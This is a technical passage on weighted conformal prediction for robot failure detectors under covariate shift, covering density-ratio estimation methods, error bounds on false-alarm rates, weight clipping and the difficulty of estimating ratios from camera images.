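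With only ten kitchens to divide up, it is hard to set aside separate data for fitting the weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that ratio models with a fixed number of parameters, such as logistic regression, can reuse the calibration covariates without harm to first order in large samples. Reusing them can even make the threshold less variable than it would be with the true weights. To measure that variability by resampling, engineers have to refit the weights on every resample. These results don't cover a large neural network trained on a few hundred images.

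Before computing weights, the engineers check the classifier's probabilities on the held-out rollouts. Among rollouts with a predicted probability near 0.8, about 80% should come from the new scenes. Accuracy alone is a poor test because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls, while the weights depend on the probability itself. In Tibshirani and colleagues' airfoil experiment, the random forest output a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. This makes the weight infinite, so they had to cap the probabilities.

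Finally, the engineers freeze the classifier and use its output to compute a weight for each successful calibration rollout and for each new rollout when it starts.

### Small classifier errors and large weight errors

Laghuvarapu and colleagues give a reason to avoid classifier odds altogether, which is that a small error in a probability near 1 can cause a large error in the weight. With equal-sized samples from the old and new scenes, a correct probability of 0.99 gives a correct weight of 99. A classifier that outputs 0.9999 is off by less than 0.01, but its weight is 9,999. One that outputs 0.98 gives a weight of 49. All three probabilities lead to the guess "new scene", so accuracy is the same for each.

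If the correct probability is 1 − δ and the classifier outputs 1 − δ², the classifier's error is below δ, but the weight's error is about 1/δ². The weight's error therefore grows as δ shrinks, even though the classifier becomes more accurate.

The held-out check needs a lot of data to catch this error. If the correct probability is 0.99, about one held-out rollout in 100 from such scenes is a source rollout. The engineers would need about 300 held-out rollouts from these scenes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one source rollout.

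How often this happens depends on the calibration set. Because the true weights average 1 over the source environments, at most about 1% of source rollouts can have a true weight of 99. A set of 50 calibration rollouts therefore has at most a 40% chance of containing one. But if it contains one and the classifier assigns it a weight of 9,999, that rollout has more than 99% of the calibration weight and determines the threshold by itself.

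### Fitting the ratio directly

*Least-squares importance fitting* skips the classifier and looks for the function w that is closest to the true ratio, measured by the average squared difference over the source environments. That difference contains the unknown ratio, but after expanding the square, only one term that depends on w still involves it. That term is the average over the source environments of w times the true ratio, which equals the average of w over the new scenes. With n source covariates x_i and N new covariates z_j, the engineers can therefore minimize

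(1/2n) Σ w(x_i)² − (1/N) Σ w(z_j).

In the dim-room example, the part of this objective that involves dim rooms is ½ × 0.2 × w² − 0.6 × w, which is smallest at w = 3.

If the source sample contains no dim rooms, the squared term disappears and the objective keeps falling as w grows. Wang and Goel prevent this by fitting only functions of the form min(w(x), B), where B is a cap. The capped version needs fewer rollouts but is harder to optimize, because it can have local minima even for linear models.

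They tested it on identifying species in wildlife camera photographs. Each of 30 trials used 20 source locations and 20 new ones, and they fitted the ratio on features from a pretrained image network. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 80% coverage target, while weighted methods averaged about 80%. Coverage varied least between trials with the capped fit, although caps of 40 and 80 were too loose and caused significant undercoverage. The test photographs came from the same 20 new locations as the unlabeled ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well the weights would work at a location outside those 20.

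*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) first estimates the relative ratio, which compares the new scenes with a mixture of new and source scenes. If the new scenes make up a tenth of the mixture, this ratio can't exceed 10, however rare x was in the source environments. The method then truncates the estimate and converts it into an ordinary likelihood ratio.

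### Kernel mean matching

*Kernel mean matching* (KMM) doesn't estimate a function at all. It chooses one weight for each source rollout so that the weighted source sample resembles the new sample on average. A kernel k(x, z) measures the similarity of two covariates and corresponds to a long list of features φ(x), whose inner products are the similarities. KMM minimizes

‖ (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/N) Σ φ(z_j) ‖²

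subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight within a small tolerance of 1. The computer never has to write out the features, because expanding the square leaves only similarities between pairs of rollouts. The distance inside the square is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the largest difference between the two samples' averages over a class of smooth functions. KMM works to the extent that the chance of a high score varies smoothly with x, as the kernel measures smoothness.

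The mass at infinity depends on the new rollout's weight, but KMM doesn't provide a weight for a rollout that starts after the weights are estimated. Laghuvarapu and colleagues leave that mass out. Engineers who want to keep it could again use the cap B as the new rollout's weight. With the paper's cap of 30 and α = 5%, they would then need about 570 calibration rollouts to get a finite threshold.

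### KMM-CP and its selection step

KMM-CP, the method of Laghuvarapu and colleagues, includes a selective version to handle poor overlap. When some new items resemble no source item, ordinary KMM puts large weights on the nearest source items. The selective version also gives each new item j a weight a_j between 0 and 1, and matches the weighted source sample to the new sample weighted by a_j. The a_j must average at least 0.5, and the optimizer tends to push each one toward 0 or 1. The method then drops the new items with a_j below 0.2 and runs ordinary KMM on the rest. The coverage guarantee applies to the remaining items and holds only in the limit of large samples.

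They tested it on five molecular datasets. The 15% of molecules farthest from the center of each dataset formed the test set, and X was a list of 64 numbers from the last hidden layer of the prediction network. The setting closest to a failure detector is the one in which they calibrated on a single class. The table gives the share of test molecules in that class whose true label fell outside the prediction set, with a target of 10%, averaged over five training runs:

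| Dataset | Unweighted | Logistic classifier | KMM | KMM with selection | Test molecules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutagenicity) | 19.1% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 11.1% | 71% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 48.2% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins (blood–brain barrier) | 63.3% | 61.4% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 60% |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 11.6% | 77% |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | 33.3% | 3.1% | 24.1% | 13.9% | 62% |

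At this target, the logistic classifier looks better than KMM on four of the five datasets, though its HIV result is misleading. Coverage on HIV was 96.9% at every target from 50% to 90%, so the threshold barely moved. This happens when a single score has at least 40% of the weight, as in the argument about small classifier errors. On a robot, a threshold stuck that high would cause few false alarms but miss many failures.

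KMM does better when the comparison includes all coverage targets from 50% to 90% and counts both over- and under-coverage as errors. With one threshold for both classes, the average gap between actual and target coverage was 24.4 percentage points without weights, 17.8 with the logistic classifier and 11.3 with KMM. The best earlier method, which estimated the two densities separately from eight numbers per molecule and divided them, had a gap of 14.0 points. Adding selection to KMM reduced the gap to 6.3 points, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of a reduction of over 50% from the best earlier method. But the selective version skipped 23–42% of the test molecules, presumably the hardest ones, while the other methods handled all of them. Without selection, KMM's gap is 19% smaller than that of the best earlier method.

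The approach fell short on BBB-Martins, which had the smallest calibration set, at 305 molecules. Even after selection, the error rate was still four times the target. Leaving out the mass at infinity probably contributed, since a molecule with a weight of 30 would hold about 9% of the total. The selection rule may also have kept too many molecules, because it has to retain about half of the test set even if only a tenth of the set overlaps with the calibration data.

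A chemist can set aside molecules that the method rejects, but a robot still needs monitoring in a kitchen the method rejects. A person would therefore have to watch the robot or collect calibration rollouts there.

### Collecting data before the alarm works

Estimating the weights requires data from the new scenes before the detector has a valid threshold there. This is a small problem if X is the first image or is computed from it, because photographs of starting arrangements are enough. The photographs need to show the arrangements the robot will face, including the messy ones.

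Engineers need full rollouts if X includes the robot's behavior or if they want to compare failure scores. The robot has no reliable alarm during these rollouts, so somebody has to supervise it, and that person can also record whether each attempt succeeded. Nineteen recorded successes in one kitchen are enough to set an ordinary threshold there at α = 5%, without weights. Reweighting therefore saves the most work when photographs are easy to take and rollouts are slow or risky, or when the robot will visit many kitchens briefly.

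There is no general rule for how much unlabeled data is enough. In Wang and Goel's guarantee, the required number of unlabeled examples grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the permitted coverage error takes 16 times as many. That number can't be calculated from the formula because some of its constants are unspecified. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* likewise assumes that the size of the unlabeled sample grows as a power of the size of the labeled one. A bound from Mittal and Gupta has no unknown constants, but it is far too loose to use for planning. It requires about 15 trillion examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an average weight error of at most 0.05 when choosing among 100 candidate classifiers with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

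In the dim-room example, the estimated weight of a dim room relative to a bright one is 3/0.5 = 6. With 300 source and 100 new rollouts, all in different rooms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 9.8. If the same rollouts came from 40 rooms, ten per room, the interval would widen to about 1.3 to 28. These intervals are for a covariate with only two values, and an image can take vastly more.

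### Checks that need no labels

The true ratio averages 1 over the source environments, so correctly scaled weights should average about 1 on source rollouts not used to fit them. Wang and Goel use the shortfall below 1 to estimate how much probability a cap on the weights has removed. An average of 0.7 would mean that the weights leave out roughly 30% of the new scenes' probability, either because of the cap or because no source rollout resembles those scenes. An average of 1 is only weak evidence that the weights are accurate, since setting every weight to 1 gives the same average.

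A stricter check compares the weighted source sample with the new sample. The two should have similar average brightness and numbers of objects, and a second classifier trained on the weighted data should tell them apart no better than chance. Laghuvarapu and colleagues add the MMD to 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size, to capture both poor matching and uneven weights. Ranking methods by this sum closely matched ranking them by coverage error. The sum favors KMM, which minimizes the MMD directly, so engineers should compute the sum on held-out rollouts. The sum also can't be read as a false-alarm rate. In the theorem behind it, the term for uneven weights alone stays above five percentage points until n_eff reaches about 15,000.

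If the new sample includes full rollouts, engineers can also compare failure scores with the two-sample test from *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*. The test's power depends mainly on the size of the smaller sample. With 50 new rollouts and a very large source sample, its standard form reliably detects only differences well above 19 percentage points between the two cumulative score distributions. It could easily miss a shift that doubles a false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

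Engineers can also test the whole procedure on source data. If they randomly divide the source rooms into two groups and treat one as new, the weights should be close to 1. Tibshirani and colleagues ran a similar test on unshifted airfoil data. Logistic regression gave almost the same intervals as no weighting, while the random forest made coverage slightly more variable. For a harder test, engineers can hold out the dimmest or most cluttered source rooms, estimate the weights from images alone, and use the recorded outcomes to count false alarms.

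## How estimation error raises the false-alarm rate

Any estimate of the likelihood ratio w(x) contains errors, and the fifth premise is that these errors move the false-alarm rate only slightly from α. Mittal and Gupta bound the effect by treating the wrong weights as the exact weights for a different environment. The conformal guarantee holds in that environment, so the false-alarm rate in the real new scenes can exceed α by at most the difference between that environment and the real one.

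### The surrogate environment

Let ŵ(x) be the estimated weight and Z its average over the source environments. Multiplying the source frequency of each x by ŵ(x)/Z gives new frequencies that add up to 1. An imaginary *surrogate environment* with these frequencies and the same distribution of scores given x as the source has the exact likelihood ratio ŵ(x)/Z. The constant Z cancels from the weighted quantile, so the engineers' threshold is correct for the surrogate environment, and a successful rollout there sets off the alarm with probability at most α.

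For any given calibration set, the successful rollouts that would set off the alarm form a fixed set. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of outcomes. Moving from the surrogate environment to the new scenes can therefore raise the probability of a false alarm by at most this distance. Averaging over calibration sets gives

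P(false alarm in the new scenes) ≤ α + TV(new scenes, surrogate environment).

With α = 0.10 and a distance of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.15, and it can reach that bound. Suppose the estimated weights imply that 10% of new successes involve transparent containers, but the real share is 15%, and successes with transparent containers always score higher than the rest. With a very large calibration set, the threshold falls just below their scores, so all 15% set off the alarm.

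The bound still needs covariate shift and overlap, and the engineers must fit the weights on data separate from the calibration rollouts.

In the dim-room example, the correct relative weight of a dim room was 6. The 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from about 3.7 to 9.8 with every rollout in a different room, and from about 1.3 to 28 with ten rollouts per room. The table shows the false-alarm rate at α = 10% when the estimate falls at either end of these intervals. The last column assumes a very large calibration set and that every dim success scores higher than every bright one.

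| Estimated relative weight | Dim rooms in the surrogate environment | Distance from the new scenes | Bound on false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 60% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3.7 | 48% | 0.12 | 22% | 12.5% |
| 9.8 | 71% | 0.11 | 21% | 8.5% |
| 1.3 | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 24.5% |
| 28 | 88% | 0.28 | 38% | 6.9% |

The distance doesn't depend on the direction of the error, so the bound also rises when the engineers give dim rooms too much weight. The actual false-alarm rate then falls below α, and the detector misses more failures. A relative weight of 1.3 is hardly better than no weighting, which would give a false-alarm rate of 30%.

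### From classifier loss to a bound on false alarms

The distance equals half the average of |w(x) − ŵ(x)/Z| over the source environments, and it is never more than the average of |w(x) − ŵ(x)|. So an average weight error of 0.05 adds at most 5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. If the estimated weights average exactly 1, the same error adds at most 2.5 points, a result that Pournaderi credits to Lei and Candès.

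A few rare scenes can dominate this average. Suppose 0.1% of source rollouts have a correct weight of 99, so scenes like theirs make up 9.9% of the new ones. If the small classifier error described earlier raises this weight to 9,999, such scenes make up 92% of the surrogate environment, and the distance is 0.82.

In robot failure detection, weight errors can raise the false-alarm rate further because the classifier compares all rollouts, while false alarms concern only successful ones. Scenes where the policy usually succeeds make up a larger share of successful rollouts than of all rollouts, and the weight errors may be concentrated in those scenes. In the worst case, the increase in the false-alarm rate is the average weight error over all rollouts divided by the success rate in the new scenes. At a success rate of 50%, an average weight error of 0.05 could add ten percentage points instead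 of five.

Engineers don't know the average weight error either, since it contains the true ratio. Mittal and Gupta therefore relate it to the classifier's *log loss*, the average of −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. Let Δ be the excess log loss, meaning the classifier's loss minus that of the best possible classifier. Let ρ be the share of new-scene rollouts in the pooled data, and suppose the engineers keep all the classifier's probabilities between γ and 1 − γ. Then

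average |w − ŵ| ≤ (1/(ργ)) × √(Δ/2).

The proof uses two probabilities that x comes from the new scenes: the classifier's estimate h(x) and the correct value η(x). The average weight error over the source environments equals 1/ρ times the average of |η − h|/(1 − h) over the pooled data. Since 1 − h is at least γ, this error is at most 1/(ργ) times the average of |η − h|. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the average of |η − h| by √(Δ/2).

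The replacement makes the bound loose. It treats every rollout as if the classifier were as certain as the limits allow, when most probabilities are much further from 1. With equal samples and γ = 0.05, Δ would have to be below about 0.000003 to guarantee an average weight error of at most 0.05. (Random guessing has a log loss of 0.69.)

Δ is also hard to measure because only the classifier's excess over the best possible log loss affects the weights, and nobody knows the best possible loss for real kitchens. A held-out log loss of 0.4 could come from an excellent classifier on two similar sets of scenes or from a poor classifier on two very different ones.

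### The Franka experiment

Mittal and Gupta could measure all these quantities in their Franka experiment because they chose the shift. The 192 transitions came from 15 episodes in which the arm picked, pushed or folded objects. Each transition consisted of two camera frames, the robot's action and the frame that followed. The score was a world model's error in predicting features of that last frame.

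To create a shift, they ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved and scaled the ranks to a number g between −1 and 1. They drew calibration transitions with probability proportional to exp(−λg) and test transitions with probability proportional to exp(λg), where λ sets the strength of the shift. The correlation between g and the prediction error was 0.80, so a stronger shift raised the test scores, as moving to harder scenes might.

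Each of 50 repetitions used 500 calibration and 10,000 test transitions, drawn with replacement. The learned weights came from a logistic regression on g, fitted to a separate sample. The table shows coverage, the share of test scores at or below the threshold, for a target of 90%. The share above the threshold is the counterpart of a false-alarm rate.

| λ | Distance between calibration and test | No weights | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size (learned) |
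|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, the correct weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. The error rate on test scores was 45% with the unweighted threshold and 9.1% with learned weights. The effective sample size fell from 500 to 73, but average coverage stayed on target because uneven weights make a threshold less precise without biasing it toward the wrong environment.

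The surrogate environment for the learned weights differed from the test distribution by only 0.9%, which guaranteed coverage of at least 89.1%. The log-loss bound guaranteed only 66.5%, even though the classifier's excess loss was below 0.0001. Engineers relying on that bound would have had to allow for a 33.5% error rate, when the actual rate was 9.1%.

The experiment confirms the bounds under favorable conditions but doesn't test a failure detector. The scores measured how well a world model predicted one step, and were not used to distinguish successful rollouts from failures. Calibration and test data were drawn from the same 192 transitions, so the two distributions were certain to overlap, and the experiment didn't test a robot in a new scene.

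### Clipping trades variance for bias

Clipping the weights prevents a few calibration rollouts from determining the threshold, but it also changes the surrogate environment by making the scenes with the largest weights rarer.

Capping the weights did more harm than good in the Franka experiment. At the strongest shift, a cap of five raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but increased the surrogate environment's distance from the test distribution from 0.9% to 18.7%. Coverage fell to 83.8%, which raised the error rate from 9.1% to 16.2%. About half of the test transitions had a correct weight above five, so the cap removed much of the correction that the shift required. Despite the larger effective sample size, coverage was no steadier at this target. Its 95% confidence interval over the 50 repetitions was about three percentage points wide with or without the cap.

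Wang and Goel found the opposite on wildlife photographs, where small caps kept coverage near the target and large ones caused serious undercoverage. The results probably differ because the large weights had different causes. The Franka classifier estimated its large weights accurately, so capping them only added bias. An image model fitted to 40 camera locations can produce large weights by overfitting, and a cap removes some of that error.

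Overfitting is especially likely when a rare kind of source scene becomes slightly more common. Wang and Goel construct a case in which the test distribution differs from the source only by a small extra share θ of examples from a tiny region. Ignoring this shift lowers coverage by at most θ. But if the source sample contains no examples from that region and the new sample contains several, an unrestricted estimator greatly overestimates the ratio there, and correcting for the shift can do more harm than ignoring it.

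Capping the weights can also work well when the true ratio has no upper limit. In another of their examples, the ratio is 1/(2√x) for x distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of its square is infinite, so unclipped weights are very unstable, and ignoring the shift can lower coverage by 25 percentage points. A cap of B leaves out only 1/(4B) of the probability under the new distribution, or one percentage point for B = 25.

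Wang and Goel estimate how much probability the cap leaves out and lower the target error rate by that amount. In the dim-room example, capping the weight of 3 at 2.8 leaves out 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the new probability, so engineers who accept 10% false alarms would aim for 6%, with a further margin for sampling error. This correction fails when the cap is much too low. The Franka cap left out roughly a quarter of the test probability, so no finite threshold can compensate for it at α = 10%.

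The guarantee also has a term for misspecification, which arises when none of the functions the engineers are fitting is close to the true ratio. The engineers can't tell from the data how large this term is, so they can't compensate for it.

### Weight errors that affect the score

The total variation distance allows for the worst possible set of outcomes, but a detector with a single threshold only uses sets of the form "score above t". Pournaderi replaces the distance with the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions in the new scenes and in the surrogate environment. Weight errors affect this difference only if they are correlated with the score. If the estimated weights imply that 80% of new kitchens have red walls when the real share is 30%, the total variation distance is 0.5, but the false-alarm rate doesn't change if wall color is unrelated to the scores of successful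 rollouts.

Pournaderi demonstrated this in a simulation with five covariates, only one of which shifted. A kernel method estimated the ratio poorly from 1,000 source and 1,000 new examples, with an average weight error of 0.69 and a distance of 0.19. But the score distribution was off by only 0.003, because most of the error lay in directions that didn't affect the score. The weighted threshold's error rate exceeded the 10% target for 52% of calibration sets, about as often as expected with the true weights.

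The kernel weights could not support a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. The largest weight was about 36, compared with 4 for the true ratio. The safety margin grows with the largest weight, and with 2,000 calibration points it was 20 percentage points, twice the error target, so the threshold was infinite. Logistic regression on 4,000 examples from each distribution kept the largest weight to 4.5 and the margin to 4.5 points.

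Weight errors may not be as harmless in robot failure detection, because a domain classifier's errors depend on the same visual features of the scene as a failure score that measures how unfamiliar the images look. Action-consistency scores such as STAC may be less affected by these errors, since STAC's false-alarm rate barely changed when Agia rescaled the boxes.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, express the same idea as a product. The effect of wrong weights on the false-alarm rate is at most

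(average weight error) × (half the largest difference in false-alarm rates between kinds of scene at the same threshold).

For example, suppose two kinds of scene are equally common and have false-alarm rates of 15% and 5% at some threshold. Both weights should be 1, but the engineers use 0.8 and 1.2. Their weighted estimate of the false-alarm rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 15% + 0.5 × 1.2 × 5% = 9%, but the true rate is 10%. This one-point gap equals the average weight error (0.2) multiplied by half the difference between the two rates (five points). Lou and Luo prove that the worst case can come arbitrarily close to this product, so no bound of the same form can be tighter.

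Engineers can therefore reduce the risk by improving the score as well as the weights. If successful rollouts had the same score distribution in every kind of scene, wrong weights would not raise the false-alarm rate on average. The weights would also be unnecessary, because the ordinary threshold would remain valid under covariate shift.

### What unlabeled rollouts can't show

In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) show that, without further assumptions, engineers cannot use their unlabeled rollouts to prove that the remaining error is small. Unless the shift or the distribution of outcomes given x is known in advance, any method with a finite-sample guarantee must, with high probability, return infinitely large prediction sets. A failure detector with the corresponding guarantee would almost never sound an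 alarm. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) contains a similar result and explains that it doesn't contradict the theorem for known weights, because knowing the ratio rules out many of the distributions that the data would otherwise allow.

An example in Mittal and Gupta's appendix shows how a shift can escape detection. The range of a covariate is divided into very many equal cells. Source rollouts are spread evenly across them, while new rollouts are 50% more common in even-numbered cells and 50% less common in odd-numbered ones. The distance between the two distributions is 0.25, however narrow the cells are. If the cells are narrow enough, almost no two recorded rollouts share one, so the samples look as if nothing had shifted. The engineers would then set every weight close to 1. If the threshold flags 20% of successes in even cells and none in odd cells, the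 false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15% without warning.

Real scenes are unlikely to alternate like this, because similar-looking kitchens usually become more or less common together. But that is a smoothness assumption, which a finite sample can't establish. If the engineers record full rollouts in the new scenes, they can compare failure scores, but they still don't know which high scores came from successful rollouts.

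Lou and Luo give a less artificial example using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They shifted the test set toward images that a classifier was uncertain about, and estimated the weights with logistic regression. The error rate was supposed to exceed 10% for no more than 5% of calibration sets. It did so for 6.5% of them when the regression's inputs included direct measures of uncertainty. This rose to 28.0% when the only inputs were the classifier's ten class probabilities, because the regression couldn't represent the shift using those alone.

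The usual checks would not have caught the bad weights. The weights were nearly equal, so the effective sample size was about 80% of the calibration set, and the domain classifier's accuracy looked unremarkable. A low effective sample size can indicate extreme weights, but a high one may only mean that the domain classifier failed to detect the shift. A robot's domain classifier that failed to detect clutter would pass the same checks.

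Yang and colleagues estimate both the weights and, for each x, the probability that the score exceeds the threshold. The bias of their method depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so it is small if either estimate is accurate enough. This property, called *double robustness*, gives a guarantee only in the limit of large samples, but robot engineers would have to learn the second estimate from a few dozen successful rollouts.

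### Intervals instead of single weights

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaces each estimated weight with an interval that should contain the true weight. The method sorts examples into bins by the output of a domain classifier, counts the source and new examples in each bin, and computes confidence limits for their ratio. It then assumes the worst weights within those limits, which in a failure detector would mean giving calibration successes that score above a candidate threshold their highest possible weight and the others their lowest. If the estimated false-alarm rate is still acceptable, it is acceptable for every combination of weights in the intervals.

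In the dim-room example, the relative weights from 3.7 to 9.8 correspond to weights of about 2.4 to 3.6 for dim rooms and 0.36 to 0.65 for bright ones. If dim successes again always score higher and the calibration set is very large, the threshold from the correct weights would flag 17% of dim successes, for an overall false-alarm rate of 10%. The threshold from the intervals flags 11% of dim successes, for an overall rate of 6.7%. The engineers avoid the 12.5% rate they risked with a single estimate, but the higher threshold misses more failures.

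Park and colleagues found a similar trade-off in nine image-classification tests, most of which changed the style of the images or corrupted them. The target was an error rate of at most 10%. With intervals, the average error rate was between 4.9% and 7.8% in every test. Weighted conformal prediction with single estimates went over 10% in five of the nine, though never above 11.6%. But intervals also made the sets of possible labels larger. On corrupted photographs, the interval method listed 36 labels on average, compared with 16 for a version that used single weights estimated from bins.

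The impossibility result still applies to the intervals, because their validity depends on how smoothly the source and new distributions vary within a bin. Park and colleagues set the permitted variation by hand and leave a rigorous way of estimating it to future work. Pournaderi proves a version for the weighted quantile that doesn't discard calibration data at random, but it also assumes the intervals are valid.

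### A Bayesian threshold

Lou and Luo's *weighted Bayesian conformal prediction* addresses a different uncertainty, which comes from having only a random sample of calibration rollouts. The method multiplies each rollout's weight by a random number from an exponential distribution and rescales the results to add up to 1. An extra share of the weight stands for the unseen rollout, which the method counts as a false alarm. Each set of random weights gives one plausible version of the score distribution in the new scenes. After generating many versions, the method chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α in, say, 95% of them, but never a threshold below the weighted quantile.

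This method gives engineers a threshold with a stated level of confidence and a measure of how much that threshold could vary with different calibration rollouts. In a simulated regression task with 200 calibration points, its error rate exceeded the 10% target in 5.0% of trials. A weighted method that controls only the average error exceeded the target in 42.8% of trials, and two unweighted methods exceeded it in 85% and 92%.

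With very little data, the method usually returns no threshold. In a simulation with ten calibration points, equivalent to about seven after weighting, it found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials, even though the target error rate was a lenient 40%.

But the method treats the estimated weights as correct. The 28.0% in the Fashion-MNIST test came from this Bayesian procedure, which accurately measured the uncertainty about the surrogate environment instead of the real one. Lou and Luo suggest treating the weights as uncertain too, so that doubtful weights would widen the range of plausible thresholds, but leave this to future work.

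## Why camera images make the ratio hard to estimate

Most of the examples so far described a scene by a single fact, such as whether the room is dim. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and the embedding that a VLA computes from it may contain thousands. With that much detail, a domain classifier can often tell every new scene from every source scene, which makes its weights useless.

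Some likelihood ratios are easy to calculate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The probability that each policy gives to each action is known, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio. The method assumes that the situations the policies face stay the same. When the scenes change, engineers have to estimate the ratio from samples, because nobody has a formula for the probability of a camera image.

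### Separation by wallpaper

Suppose the source rooms have plain walls and the new kitchens have patterned wallpaper. Wallpaper doesn't affect whether the robot drops a cup, but a domain classifier can lower its loss by using any difference between the two samples. Once the classifier separates them by wallpaper, its loss is almost zero, and also using clutter or lighting, which may affect whether the robot fails, would lower it little further. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a classifier's parameters practically stop updating at this point.

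Embeddings can have the same problem. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) tested for it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. For 15 combinations of corruption and severity, Meghrazi and Li trained a classifier to tell clean from corrupted photographs by their embeddings. They called a combination a wall if the classifier ranked a random corrupted photograph above a random clean one at least 95% of the time.

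For an ordinary image network, old and new images were almost perfectly separable in three cases, and the network's top guess was wrong for 77% of the photographs in those cases. A network trained to withstand corruption had six such cases, but its top guess was wrong for only 17% of the photographs. A model can therefore still work fairly well when old and new images are almost perfectly separable.

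### Missing overlap, thin overlap and overfitting

Perfect separation can mean that overlap is truly missing, as it was for the eleventh kitchen. Chen and colleagues also describe distributions that concentrate on different thin sets. This could happen if a replacement camera gave every image a slight blue tint. No image could then come from both cameras, even if the tint made no difference to the arm.

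The overlap between old and new scenes can also be too small to use, because many small differences add up. Suppose an embedding consists of independent, normally distributed features, and each feature's mean shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation in the new scenes. The table shows how well the best possible classifier could tell old scenes from new ones, given equal numbers of each. It also shows the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new scenes, measured in nats.

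| Shifted features | Best possible accuracy | KL divergence | Effective sample size with exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.02 nats | M/1.04 |
| 100 | 84% | 2 nats | M/55 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 20 nats | M/(2 × 10¹⁷) |

The ratio is finite everywhere in this example, so overlap holds. But with 1,000 features, even the exact weights would leave no usable calibration data. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows a related problem in comparing treated and untreated patients. In several cases, if the probability of treatment stays away from 0 and 1 as the number of covariates grows, the average difference in covariate means must shrink to zero. Engineers who assume a bounded ratio for a long embedding are therefore assuming that most of its features hardly change.

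Finally, the samples can be separable even if nothing has changed. With 100 source rollouts, 100 new rollouts and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, a linear classifier has more coefficients than rollouts, so it can generally separate them however they are labeled. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) shows that, for large samples whose labels are unrelated to the features, the fitted coefficients become infinite when there are more than half as many features as samples. An embedding of 1,000 numbers would therefore need more than 2,000 rollouts in total to keep the coefficients finite.

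*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends this result to labels that depend on the features. The limit then depends on how strong that relationship is. A real shift makes separation easier, so the engineers need still more rollouts. A penalty on large coefficients keeps them finite, but the strength of the penalty largely determines how extreme the weights are.

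Testing the classifier on held-out rooms reveals overfitting. High accuracy on those rooms shows that the two distributions really differ, but not whether they overlap slightly or not at all. More unlabeled rollouts help only with overfitting.

### Silence or the old threshold

Suppose the wallpaper separates the scenes perfectly. The engineers have equal samples from both places and keep the classifier's probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Every calibration rollout then gets a probability of 0.05 and every new rollout gets 0.95, so the weights are

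calibration rollout: 0.05/0.95 = 0.053

new rollout: 0.95/0.05 = 19.

With 100 calibration rollouts, the total calibration weight is 5.3, and the mass at infinity is 19/(5.3 + 19), or 78%. The threshold is therefore infinite for any α below 0.78, and the detector cannot raise an alarm. At α = 0.1, a finite threshold requires a total calibration weight of at least 19 × 9 = 171, or 171 × 19 = 3,249 calibration rollouts. At α = 0.05, it requires 6,859 rollouts.

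Whether the alarm works now depends on the limits the engineers chose for the probabilities. At α = 0.1, limits of 0.01 and 0.99 would raise the requirement from 3,249 rollouts to 88,209, and limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would lower it to 144. With 200 calibration rollouts and limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold is the sixth-highest score, compared with the 20th-highest without weights. But all calibration rollouts still have equal weight, however closely they resemble the new kitchens, so the result is the same as using the unweighted rule with a smaller α.

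Some implementations, such as KMM-CP, leave out the new rollout's weight. The 100 calibration rollouts then share all the probability mass equally, so the threshold at α = 0.1 is the 90th-smallest score, slightly lower than the 91st-smallest that ordinary conformal prediction would use. This brings back the false alarms that the weights were supposed to prevent. For the novelty detectors that Agia tested on rescaled boxes, the ordinary threshold flagged every successful rollout.

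The same collapsed classifier can therefore produce a detector that never raises an alarm or one that raises alarms as often as it would without the correction for shift. In the second case, the effective sample size of the calibration rollouts doesn't reveal the problem, because their weights are equal and it takes its highest possible value, 100. It drops to 1.6 if the engineers include the new rollout. They can also check the average weight on source rollouts, which should be about 1 but is 0.053 here.

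Other estimators collapse too, including the capped least-squares fit of Wang and Goel. If the classes of functions they fit can separate the source rollouts from the new ones, the estimate that minimizes the loss is zero on every source rollout and equal to the cap on every new one.

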